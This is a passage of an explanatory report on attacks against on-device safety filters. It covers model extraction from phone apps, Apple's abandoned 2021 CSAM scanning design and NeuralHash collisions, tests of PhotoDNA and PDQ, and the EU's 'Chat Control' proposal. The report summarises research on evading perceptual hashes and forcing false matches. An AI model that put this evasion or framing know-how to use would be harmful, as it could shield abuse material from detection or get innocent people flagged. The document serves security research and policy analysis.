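Extracting a model is useful for evasion only if it helps the attacker find alterations that work. Researchers have tested whether it does, using different kinds of access to apps. Most of the results below come from the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues. The count of 38 apps comes from the survey by Huang and colleagues, who call the attack gray-box because it relied on partial knowledge of the models.

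| Attacker's access | Tested on | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, using rebuilt models | 244 real-world models | Success rate of attacks | 89%, against 10% for black-box methods |
| White-box, using rebuilt models | 1,250 commercial apps | Apps with a potential weakness | 47% |
| Gray-box, using related public models | 53 Android apps | Apps attacked successfully | 38 apps (72%) |
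| Inputs and outputs only | 10 real-world apps | Average success rate | 66.6% |
| Inputs and outputs only | Drebin, a malware detector | Success rate of attacks | 99%, with 77 queries on average |

Zhou and colleagues' test on 244 models is the only one in the table that directly compares white-box and black-box access. Models on phones usually lack the functions that white-box attacks need, and some developers may have counted on this for protection. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt nearly 93 percent of the models with those functions. White-box attacks then succeeded almost nine times as often as black-box ones, which is good evidence that having the weights can help attackers a great deal.

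Hiding the weights does not guarantee a success rate as low as 10 percent, since the attack on ten apps averaged 66.6 percent without them. The gap between that figure and 89 percent does not measure how much the weights help an attacker, because the researchers attacked different models doing different jobs. The percentages also measure different things, because Wu and colleagues, who tested the 1,250 apps, counted those with a potential weakness, a much looser standard than a successful attack. The 53 apps were not a random sample, since all of them used models adapted from existing ones.

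The researchers who attacked ten apps ran the apps themselves, collected inputs and outputs, and trained substitute models on them. Deng and colleagues (2022) also built substitutes from how apps behaved. No server operator was counting the queries, so the results of query-only attacks on apps are a poor guide to how well the same methods would work against a server.

### How far these results apply to safety filters

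Most of the apps in these surveys did not filter harmful content. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted mainly recognised faces, identity documents and bank cards, or checked that a living person was in front of the camera. A few detected malware, which is closer to a safety filter. None of these tasks resembles the nudity detection that Google's SafetyCore provides on Android phones. The surveys show that developers often fail to keep models secret, but they do not measure how often filters can be evaded.

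Several attacks also assume access that a remote attacker rarely has. In one study, researchers compromised 54 of 116 apps by inserting malicious functions into their models. In another, changing the code that prepares an image for the model worked on 82 percent of 320 apps. Either attack would work on someone else's phone only if that person were using the altered app. A fraudster who could arrange that would have little need to disguise a message from the app's filter.

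Huang and colleagues caution that an attacker must still get an altered input into the victim's copy of the model, but a phisher does this just by writing the page the filter examines. The two Chrome studies are therefore better evidence about safety filters than the app surveys, although they cover only 235 test pages and one browser. They tested what researchers could do and did not measure how often criminals do it.

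There is less evidence about local filters that read private messages. Huang and colleagues found that research on models that run on phones has concentrated on image classification and hardly examined language tasks. Like Chrome's filter, a scam filter that reads text messages faces an attacker who chooses the words, but the success rates from image apps cannot show how well it would resist attack.

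## Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on the iPhone

In August 2021 Apple announced an iPhone filter that would have looked for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos the phone was about to upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library. Chrome's phishing filter shows its verdict to anyone who opens a page, but Apple's would have hidden its verdict from the phone's owner, and from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the company wanted to "spot such photos in the cloud without looking at people's photos", according to DW's *Apple rejects privacy claims over child abuse scanning tool*. Apple dropped the plan before turning the filter on.

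The photos were going to Apple's servers anyway, and Apple held the keys to iCloud Photos in 2021, so it could have scanned them there, as Google did with the San Francisco father's photos. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who edited the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, wrote in Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that he found Apple's choice to scan on the phone puzzling. He thought one possible explanation was that Apple meant to introduce end-to-end encryption for photos later and wanted a way to keep looking for CSAM.

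### How a photo would have become a report

The check began with NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that uses a neural network to turn a picture into a 96-bit code. Microsoft's older PhotoDNA system gives similar codes to resized or recompressed copies of a picture. Caudill (2021) explains that NeuralHash is designed to give such copies identical codes, which suits the cryptography that follows. In the matching rule given earlier, Apple's distance threshold T was zero.

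NeuralHash can't recognise new abuse images. Apple (2021) stresses in its threat model review that NeuralHash is not a classifier and that Apple did not train it on CSAM. About 30 of the father's photos for the doctor would have had to match listed images by accident before Apple saw any of them.

NCMEC and other child safety organisations would have sent Apple the codes for known images, but not the pictures. Apple promised to use only codes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted. It then had to put the list of codes on every iPhone without letting anyone read it.

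*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the cryptography behind the plan. PSI stands for private set intersection, a way for two parties to find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. The method uses points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can add together or multiply by a whole number. Nobody knows a practical way to find the multiplier from a point and its multiple. Apple picks a secret multiplier α and publishes αG, where G is a fixed public point. It converts each listed code x into a point H(x) and stores αH(x) in a table that ships with the phone's operating system, iOS. Apple fills the empty places in the table with random points, which nobody without α can tell apart from the entries for listed codes.

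For a photo with code y, the phone looks up the point P at the place in the table that y determines. It picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes:

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γ(αG)

The phone encrypts information about the photo with a key made from S. It sends Apple the result and Q, but not S. If y is on the list, P is αH(y), so S equals αQ, and Apple can recover the key by multiplying Q by its secret α. If y is not on the list, S is a random point unrelated to Q, and Apple cannot decrypt anything. The phone does the same work either way, so its owner sees no difference. In the actual design, each code has two possible places in the table, and the phone does the calculation for both.

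Apple called the encrypted package a safety voucher, and the phone would have attached one to every uploaded photo. It contained the photo's code and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. A match opened only the outer layer of encryption. The inner layer used the same key for all of an account's vouchers, and the phone split this key into shares and put one in each voucher. Each share was like a point on a curve, and rebuilding the key took enough points to determine the curve, just as it takes two to determine a straight line. Only with enough shares could Apple rebuild the key and view the matching vouchers. Vouchers for photos that did not match stayed closed regardless of the number of shares.

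Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. It had found three false matches in a test on 100 million photos, but for safety it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher. If errors are independent, a threshold of 30 meets that target for libraries of up to roughly six million photos. At the assumed rate, a user with 10,000 photos would have a 1 percent chance of even one false match. But errors are not always independent. The privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), pointed out that a burst of shots of the same subject could produce several false matches from one chance resemblance.

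Apple could still have learned how many matches an account had by counting the vouchers whose outer layer opened. The phone therefore replaced some vouchers at random with synthetic ones, whose outer layer always opens but which contain a useless share. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) gives the example of an account with 95 vouchers that open, 25 of them real matches and 70 synthetic. Apple would not have enough real shares to open the inner layer and could not tell which vouchers were real matches.

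Apple's review claims that below the threshold its servers "learn nothing about any of the user's photos", which is slightly too strong. By Bhowmick and colleagues' own definition, the server learns which vouchers are either real or synthetic matches, and therefore which photos are not on the list. Rescorla adds that if Apple knew how often phones sent synthetic vouchers, it could estimate the number of real matches in an account and, fairly precisely, the rate of real matches across all users.

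Once an account passed the threshold, Apple would have run a second perceptual hash, kept unpublished on its servers, on the low-resolution copies. This was meant to reject pictures altered to cause a false match in NeuralHash, since they should not also match under a hash that the attacker has never seen. Human reviewers would have looked at the remaining matches. If they confirmed CSAM, they would have closed the account and reported the user to NCMEC, and the user could have appealed.

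The reviewers had no original images to compare and judged only whether a picture showed CSAM. A government that got the code of a political picture onto the list would therefore also have needed the reviewers to cooperate.

### White-box access without an oracle

The right-hand column of this table covers attackers as well as ordinary owners.

| | Apple | Anyone with an iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash model | Known | Readable by anyone who extracts it from iOS |
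| Images behind the list | Hidden | Hidden |
| Codes on the list | Known | Hidden by the secret multiplier |
| Whether a particular photo matched | Uncertain until the threshold, because of synthetic vouchers | Hidden |
| Contents of vouchers that did not match | Hidden, though Apple could read the uploaded photos themselves | The owner's own photos |
| Second hash | Known | Hidden |

The plan let attackers inspect the internals of the hash model but gave them no direct way to test whether an image matched the list. Bhowmick and colleagues explained that if phone owners could see how many of their photos had matched, they could add test images, watch whether the number changed and so learn what was on the list. The only visible sign of matches would have been a closed account, after about 30 matches and a human review.

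Rescorla expected some of the codes to leak anyway, because anyone who has a listed image and the model can compute its code. He also suspected that a quantum computer could one day recover Apple's secret multiplier and with it the whole list. Apple could not have recalled the copies of the table already on people's phones. He had the same worry about the vouchers of innocent photos. According to the analysis in Decentralized Thoughts, though, the keys to those vouchers are random and unrelated to Apple's secret, so a cipher with a long enough key should still protect them.

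Apple wanted outside researchers to be able to confirm that iPhones compared photos only with the list, so it did not also try to hide NeuralHash. It planned to ship the same list to every iPhone in the world and publish a fingerprint of it, which users could compare with the one on their own device. Independent auditors could have checked on Apple's premises that the list contained only codes the organisations had supplied.

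Rescorla doubted in *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (Educated Guesswork) that this would give much assurance. Users would have to trust the phone to report its own fingerprint accurately, and most of iOS is closed source. Two governments could also agree to put each other's pictures on their lists. Because the list was blinded to keep attackers from reading it, users couldn't check what was on it either. *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) says that cryptography secured some parts of the system, but only Apple's policy limited it to CSAM.

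### The collision of 18 August

Apple announced the plan on 5 August. Security researchers and privacy groups objected. On 13 August, Apple published the threat model review, which gave the threshold of 30 (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021) and described the second hash. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a shorter summary from the same month, mentions human review but no second hash. The security expert Bruce Schneier later said he was not convinced that the second hash had been part of the original design.

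On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that NeuralHash was already on people's iPhones, hidden in iOS 14.3, which Apple had released in December 2020. Ygvar had extracted it and rebuilt it to run on other computers. Within hours Cory Cornelius, another researcher, had made two different-looking images that NeuralHash gave the same code.

Apple replied that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. It also said it had always intended for researchers to examine the algorithm. In a call with reporters, Apple said it had expected collisions and that the second hash would catch them before a reviewer saw anything.

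Apple's reply was plausible, because Ygvar had noticed that different devices gave slightly different codes for the same picture, which would not work in a system that needs identical codes. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions as well. Apple never released a final version, so nobody could check. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, have since produced collisions in NeuralHash with black-box methods.

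By 8 September a website was showing pictures of kittens that someone had altered to have the same code as a picture of a dog. To frame somebody, an attacker would likewise have to alter a picture to match a code chosen in advance.

### How much the collision changed

In *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, Schneier (2021) called the plan "a bad idea from the start" and thought Apple had considered the cryptography but not how people would attack the system as a whole. Rescorla's answer in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* was "Not much". He thought evasion and forced matches were both obvious possibilities from the start, and was surprised only that a version of NeuralHash was already on Apple's devices.

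Rescorla conceded that Apple had no clear defence against evasion once attackers knew the algorithm. He thought this mattered little because the plan assumed that nobody would seriously try to evade the check. The plan covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone could avoid the check by not uploading. Bhowmick and colleagues similarly did not try to guarantee a correct result when owners tampered with their phones, since those owners could always withhold their photos.

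To force a match, an attacker needs a code from the hidden list as well as the algorithm. The pictures would then have had to get past the second hash and the human reviewers. Nicholas Weaver, another security researcher, told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that all an attacker could do was "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out. Even Jonathan Mayer, one of the plan's best-informed opponents, made several of the same points as Rescorla. His case against the plan did not depend on the collision. He had co-written a peer-reviewed paper on building a similar system and concluded that the technology was dangerous.

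Some critics overstated what a collision could do. Under Apple's design, passing the threshold would have revealed only low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. Hector Martin, a developer quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, imagined police sending someone more than 30 forced matches to give Apple access to the person's data, then demanding the photos from Apple. Those matches would have revealed only copies of the pictures the police had sent. Police with a warrant could already get photos from iCloud, because Apple held the keys.

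The critics had a stronger case against Apple's figure of one in a trillion. The figure covers accidental matches, and Rescorla agreed that the calculation "doesn't work at all" against someone who creates matches on purpose. An attacker who can force one match can force 30. Protection then depends on the secrecy of the list, the second hash and the reviewers.

Rescorla was unsure how well the second hash would work. If it resembled NeuralHash, pictures that fooled one might fool the other, so he wanted Apple to publish how often the two made the same mistakes. He expected human review to prevent most false reports unless the number of pictures became very large. Google's reviewers did uphold a mistake in the San Francisco case, but they were looking at a real photograph of a naked child, whereas Apple's reviewers would have seen something like a picture of a kitten.

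Rescorla was therefore right that the collision alone would probably not have gotten an innocent person reported. But the safeguards against this, a second hash and human review, were both on Apple's side. Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, objected that a system should not depend on keeping its list and server model secret. Rescorla in effect answered that a hash on a server is less exposed and easier to replace. The plan thus relied on a server-side filter to make up for the exposure of the on-device one.

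The server could not have caught a picture that had been altered so that it no longer matched. It could not have opened that picture's voucher, so it would never have run the second hash on it. Chrome's phishing filter had the same weakness in 2016.

Rescorla's argument that evasion hardly mattered also depends on users being able to avoid the check by turning off iCloud uploads. He pointed out that Apple could extend the system to photos that never go to iCloud, and perhaps to pictures shown in other companies' apps. Turning off uploads would then no longer have avoided the check, and anyone trying to hide CSAM would have had much more reason to study the model.

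### Why Apple gave up the plan

Apple postponed the plan in early September 2021 (Intego, 2021) and said in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. On the same day, it announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud Photos. This fits Rescorla's theory that Apple was preparing to encrypt photos, except that Apple introduced the encryption without the scan. Apple cannot read the photo libraries of users who turn on the setting or search them for CSAM, but it still holds the keys to everyone else's.

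Apple explained its reasons for dropping the plan in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that was pressing it to detect CSAM in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's privately stored data would create new weaknesses that data thieves could exploit. He also warned that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance and to demands to search other content and encrypted messages. Apple had concluded that it could not build such a system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

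In 2021 Apple promised to refuse any request to add other material to the list, and argued that its safeguards would expose a secret change. Abelson and colleagues were among those who thought such safeguards would not hold against governments, and by 2023 Apple was making much the same argument as its critics. Neuenschwander's reasons for the withdrawal were surveillance and theft, not forced matches, so the withdrawal is poor evidence on whether the second hash and the reviewers would have stopped forced matches.

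## NeuralHash and PhotoDNA under test

Apple never released the final version of NeuralHash, but researchers have tested the versions already on its devices. They have also tested PhotoDNA and PDQ, two perceptual hashes that other companies use on their servers. In some tests they altered pictures to see whether an attacker could evade a match or force one. In others they hashed unaltered photographs and counted the mistakes, which can affect people even when nobody is attacking them.

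### Three ways to hash a picture

NeuralHash's neural network first converts a picture into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The software then checks which side of each of 96 fixed planes the point is on, and each result gives one bit of the hash. Similar pictures give nearby points, so most of their bits match. But if a point is close to a plane, a tiny change to the picture can move the point across it and flip that plane's bit.

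Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009. It shrinks a picture, removes the colour, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and measures how the brightness changes in four directions within each square. The resulting 144 numbers are the hash. Microsoft has never published the full design, the distance measure or the threshold, and it shares the software only under confidentiality agreements. But outside researchers have tested a leaked copy that someone extracted from forensic software. More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024).

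Facebook released PDQ in 2019 and published its design. PDQ records a picture's broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits, and the distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) found it nearly perfect at recognising resized and converted pictures. It did much worse on heavier edits, which they regard as attempts to defeat detection. PDQ's designers do not claim that it resists deliberate attacks.

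### Altered pictures

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with full knowledge of its weights. Jain and colleagues used query access to evade five simpler hashes: PDQ, aHash, dHash and two versions of pHash, the open-source hash that inspired PDQ. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues also used query access, mainly to try to force matches in PhotoDNA and PDQ. All three teams used ordinary pictures from public research collections instead of abuse images, and treated some of them as if they were on a blocklist.

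| Study | Hash | What the attacker could see | Aim | Successes | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | Weights | Evasion | All of 10,000 pictures | Hardly any |
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | Weights | Forced match | 90.8% of 10,000 pictures | Patches of colour, often faint |
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ, aHash, dHash, two versions of pHash | The hash of any picture | Evasion | All of 10,000 attempts per hash, except one with aHash | Usually small, largest with PDQ |
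| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | The hash of any picture | Forced match | 17 of 30 pairs, or 27 of 30 with the best variant | Some noise |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | The hash of any picture | Forced match | 30 of 30 pairs | Heavier noise |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Match or no match | Evasion | Examples only, no rate | Slight |

The evasion rates depend on what counts as success. Struppek and colleagues counted any change in the hash, even one bit out of 96. A one-bit change would have been enough to defeat Apple's plan, which compared hashes exactly, but not a filter that tolerates a few differing bits. When they required more than half of the bits to change, they still succeeded with every picture. Those altered pictures scored 0.96 on average on a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original.

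Forcing a match is harder than avoiding one, because the attacker has to change the hash to a particular value, not just change it. Struppek and colleagues made this easier by trying to match each picture to the nearest of some 20,000 hashes computed from photographs of dogs. An attacker who knew only a few of the hashes on a list would have fewer targets to choose from and would probably succeed less often.

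Prokos and colleagues tested only 30 pairs of pictures, and they had to guess PhotoDNA's threshold. They chose a distance of 1,800 because no two of 157 unrelated photographs were closer than that. If Microsoft's threshold is stricter, some of their forced matches would fail in practice, although one picture reached a distance of 342 and still looked only slightly degraded. They forced a match with PDQ every time but consider it somewhat more robust than PhotoDNA. Even with the variants that worked best, the PDQ pictures needed about 80 percent more alteration on average.

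### What the weights added

Jain and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested attacks on the central step of pHash. Two methods that used full knowledge of this step succeeded with 98.4 and 62.2 percent of 1,000 pictures, while the query method succeeded with all of them. The informed methods looked for the smallest change that could work in theory. For some pictures, that change would have made pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which Jain and colleagues think explains the lower rate. The query method made larger changes, though in 96 percent of cases they were no more than twice the theoretical minimum.

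Knowing how a hash function works internally also saves an attacker a lot of work. With NeuralHash's weights, Struppek and colleagues needed about five rounds of calculation on average to change a picture's hash. Jain and colleagues, without such knowledge, had to compute hundreds of thousands of trial hashes for a typical picture. If each trial required an upload to a server, the operator would probably notice.

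The difference between white-box and black-box attacks is much smaller here than in Zhou and colleagues' study of app models, where white-box attacks succeeded almost nine times as often. This is probably because a hash is an unusually informative output. An attacker who can read it can measure how far each trial has moved the picture from its old hash or towards a new one. A phone that showed only whether a picture matched would reveal much less, although Prokos and colleagues produced their examples of PhotoDNA evasion with only that information.

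Prokos and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then attacked these imitations with full access to them. None of the resulting pictures forced a match in the real hashes. Abelson and colleagues are more pessimistic about evasion. They write that an alteration that works against one perceptual hash is likely to work against many others, and that another team evaded matching on a server with a limited number of queries. Both findings are plausible because forcing a match is harder than evading one. Keeping the hash on a server therefore probably does more to prevent forced matches than to prevent evasion.

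Some evasion requires no knowledge of how the hash works. Struppek and colleagues applied ordinary photo edits to 1.28 million pictures and found that these changed about 1 to 37 percent of NeuralHash's bits on average, depending on the edit. They concluded that simple editing would usually be enough to escape an exact match. Apple could not have prevented this by running NeuralHash on its servers. Having the model's weights mainly helps an evader escape a match while keeping the picture looking untouched.

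### The cost of a looser threshold

Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent images a looser threshold would flag on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. With a list of 100,000 images, PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day at a threshold of 70 differing bits, about 130 million at 85 bits, and about 1.6 billion at 90 bits. These are rough estimates based on a research collection, not on pictures people had sent each other. The attack worked at all three thresholds. At the loosest, Jain and colleagues rate the alteration as imperceptible for 73 percent of the pictures in the attack on PDQ, and for a higher share with the other hashes.

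They also doubt that waiting for several matches before acting, as Apple planned to do, would help. Their simple model compares someone who sends 1,000 pictures, 100 of them altered copies of images on the list, with someone who sends 1,000 innocent ones. The filter flags the altered images about as rarely as the innocent ones, so both people are about equally likely to reach any given number of matches. Adding altered copies to the list would probably not help either, because the attack can produce a different alteration each time.

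### Innocent pictures that match a planted one

Prokos and colleagues describe a reversed forced match, in which the innocent picture stays unaltered. Someone who wants to know who shares a certain political picture alters an illegal image so that it has the same hash, then gets it onto the blocklist. The people who compile the list see an illegal image and have no reason to object. The filter then flags everyone who sends the political picture.

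To learn anything from this, the attacker must also see the matches, so the danger comes mainly from governments, insiders and intruders in the provider's systems. A human reviewer should dismiss the matches, but by then the provider has a record of who sent the picture. Prokos and colleagues argue that review is therefore a weaker safeguard for encrypted messages than for uploads to an ordinary server, where the provider could read the content anyway. A provider could also train the hash function to serve a hidden second purpose, without changing the list.

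### Errors on unaltered photographs

In a study published at USENIX Security in 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities and the same number of pictures without people, then looked for collisions that occurred without any attempt to force them. They chose faces because abuse images often contain them and because people keep many pictures of faces on their phones.

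NeuralHash produced no natural collisions among the pictures without people and 12 among the faces. Heavily blurring the faces raised the number to 270. The celebrity photographs also included at least 4,629 known duplicates and near-duplicates, which should have matched, and the researchers counted how many the hashes missed. For PhotoDNA they used two thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended. These can't be compared with the threshold of 1,800 that Prokos and colleagues used, because the distance measure is different.

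| Hash and rule | False matches among faces | Photos hashed before the first one | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, exact match | 12 | about 70,000 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 1 | about 131,000 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 32 | about 25,000 | 17.8% |

The figure of 64.7 percent is slightly inconsistent with the paper's own counts. NeuralHash matched 1,559 of the 4,629 near-duplicates, so it missed 66.3 percent. An earlier analysis of PhotoDNA by Martin Steinebach found no false matches below a distance of 200, and found that PhotoDNA missed fewer than 1 percent of copies at the recommended thresholds.

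If each of NeuralHash's 96 bits were an independent coin toss, one would expect to hash about 280 trillion pictures before two of them collided. Faces collide much sooner partly because many of the bits lean to one side. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write pᵢ for the share of pictures in which bit i is 1. If the bits are independent, the chance that two pictures have the same hash is the product, over all 96 bits, of

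pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²

A bit that is 1 for half of all pictures has the same value in half of all pairs of pictures. A bit that is 1 for 80 percent of faces has the same value in 68 percent of pairs of faces, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 in less than 35 percent or more than 65 percent of pictures. No bits were this uneven for pictures without people. This unevenness alone would reduce the number of pictures needed for the first collision to about 12 trillion. Most of the remaining gap must come from bits that depend on each other, which the formula ignores. About 14 percent of the pairs of bits were clearly related for faces, compared with 0.2 percent for pictures without people.

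Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results and was investigating solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it now uses it for. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the model on Macs. The new version also produced 12 collisions among unblurred faces, and it produced more than the old one among blurred faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel have discussed their PhotoDNA results with Microsoft and say they apply to the version in use today.

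Nobody has repeated the test with abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to them but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper. The celebrity photographs are mostly frontal portraits, and more than 70 percent show white people. Portraits this similar probably collide more often than the varied pictures on a real phone.

For NeuralHash, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical hashes. They say Apple's documents also provided for near matches, which would catch more copies but produce more false matches. However, the cryptography Apple published compared hashes exactly, so counting only exact matches seems right.

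### Who found natural collisions first

Dwyer reported two exact natural collisions in NeuralHash in the 2021 post for the software company Roboflow, before Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel described their work as the first to demonstrate any. Dwyer hashed 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a public research collection, and found that a picture of a nail had the same hash as one of a ski, and a picture of a hatchet had the same hash as one of a nematode worm. Nearly all the other matches were between versions of the same picture, such as resized or watermarked copies.

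The 2026 paper adds the finding that celebrity faces collided more often than Dwyer's pictures did. Dwyer's pictures form about a trillion pairs, of which roughly one in 500 billion collided by mistake. Among the celebrity faces, it was one pair in 1.7 billion, a rate about 300 times higher. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no collisions in the collection without people, which is the most likely result for a collection of that size at Dwyer's rate.

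### "One in 50 billion" and "one in one trillion"

In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was "estimated at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the estimate to testimony that Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, gave to the US Congress in 2019. Farid did not explain where the number came from. The same number appears among the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, before PhotoDNA came out. Officials may therefore have quoted a design goal as a measurement.

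Under the 2008 requirements, the hash could misclassify at most one image in 50 billion and had to recognise at least 99 percent of listed images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA fails both requirements. The missed copies are good evidence that it fails the second, at least for faces. Whether it fails the first depends on whether Farid's figure of one in 50 billion refers to images or to comparisons between two images. At a distance threshold of 150, they found one false match among some 200,000 photographs, which form about 20 billion pairs. That result would not contradict a rate per comparison, though the 32 false matches at a threshold of 175 would. If the figure is a rate per image, the claim fails at either threshold. A rate that low per image would be hard to achieve in any case, because a filter compares each image with the whole list. With a million hashes on the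 list, one error per 50 billion comparisons would mean one wrongly flagged image in 50,000.

Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12 percent after appeals for 2024, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider consistent with their estimates. But people can appeal only when Meta has acted against their content, so the rate is probably a share of flagged items, not of everything Meta scanned. If so, it cannot be compared with the estimates.

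Apple's figure of one in one trillion is the claimed chance of wrongly flagging an account, not a photo. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that Apple required about 30 matches before flagging an account, yet they list the figure beside PhotoDNA's as a claimed false positive rate for NeuralHash. Because of that threshold, NeuralHash can wrongly match photos far more often than once in a trillion and Apple's figure for accounts can still be correct.

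### From one photo to one account

To estimate how errors grow with scale, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked how short an ideal hash, with fair and independent bits, would have to be to collide as often as they had observed. They call this length n′. For NeuralHash on unblurred faces it is 30.7 bits instead of 96. Among N images, the share that collide with at least one other is then

1 − (1 − 2^(−n′))^(N − 1)

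Since 2^30.7 is about 1.74 billion, the share is 0.06 percent for one million faces and about 5.5 percent for 100 million. The estimate is based on only 12 collisions, and chance alone could easily have halved or nearly doubled that number.

PhotoDNA's hash is twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, but on faces it performs like an ideal hash of 34.2 bits at a distance of 150 and 29.2 bits at 175. A longer hash therefore doesn't necessarily prevent collisions, and it can reveal more about the picture. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a picture's subject from its NeuralHash alone. It picked the right one of 85 categories 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for random guessing. This leak matters for services that compute hashes on the phone and send all of them to a server, an arrangement Microsoft offers with PhotoDNA.

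The formula applies to comparisons of images with each other, but the same reasoning works for a filter that compares them with a list. As a hypothetical example, suppose the list has one million hashes and every photo in an account shows a face. Suppose also that each photo is as likely to collide with any one listed image as two celebrity portraits are to collide with each other. Each photo would then have a 1 million in 1.74 billion chance of a false match, or about 0.057 percent. An account with 10,000 such photos would have about 5.7 false matches on average.

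If the photos are independent, the chance that this account reaches 30 false matches is about 8 in 10 trillion, just within Apple's promise. Apple had assumed an error rate of one in a million per photo, and the rate here is about 570 times higher. An account with twice as many photos, 20,000, would have about 11.5 false matches on average and about a 4 in a million chance of reaching 30, which is more than four million times the smaller account's chance. A figure calculated for a typical account can therefore greatly understate the risk for people with large libraries.

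Bursts of similar shots, which Sarah Jamie Lewis had warned about, weaken the protection further. If the 10,000 photos consist of 1,000 bursts of ten shots, and all ten shots in a burst have the same hash, three bursts that falsely match are enough to reach 30 matches. The chance of that is about 2 percent. The hashes in real bursts would vary more, since NeuralHash gave different hashes to most of the near-duplicates in the test, and this would have protected some innocent users. Apple's second hash and its reviewers would also have had to make the same mistake before anyone was reported.

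The illustration probably exaggerates the number of false matches. At the same rate, 100 million photos would produce about 57,000 false matches, but Apple reported three when it tested that many photos. Most of Apple's test pictures may not have shown faces, its list may have had far fewer than a million entries, and no outsider has checked the result. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that comparing celebrity portraits with each other is a poor model for comparing family photos with abuse images. Only an organisation with lawful access to a real list could find out how poor a model it is.

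## The European proposal to scan encrypted messages on the phone

Apple could drop its plan because no law required it to scan. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would have let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse, even in end-to-end encrypted chats. Providers can't read those chats on their servers, so the search would have had to run on users' phones. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". By December 2026 neither the EU's governments nor its parliament wanted compulsory scanning of all users, but they still disagreed about what providers may do voluntarily.

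### From detection orders to voluntary searches

The Commission's main tool was the detection order, which would have obliged a particular service to look for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the draft covered encrypted messages through client-side scanning.

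The regulation needs the approval of the European Parliament and of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. In April 2023 the Council's lawyers warned that the regulation might "compromise the essence of the rights to privacy and data protection". The quotation comes from *Council poised to endorse mass surveillance as official position for CSA Regulation* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the proposal.

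Parliament settled its position that November. Under it, only courts could issue detection orders, and only against individual users or specific groups, such as the subscribers to one channel. According to a summary by the Council of the EU (2026), the orders could cover known and new images, but not grooming or end-to-end encrypted messages.

The governments took two years longer to agree. In 2024 Belgium, which then chaired the Council, proposed scanning visual content on the device at the moment of upload and called this "upload moderation". Opponents replied in a *Joint Statement* that the new name was "a mere cosmetic change". Denmark tried again in October 2025 and also failed to win enough support. In a note to the other governments, the Danish chair blamed the compulsory scanning, which had raised concerns about fundamental rights and cyber security (Council of the EU, 2025). Denmark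 then dropped the scanning requirement, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* recounts, and on 26 November 2025 the governments agreed on a negotiating mandate without detection orders.

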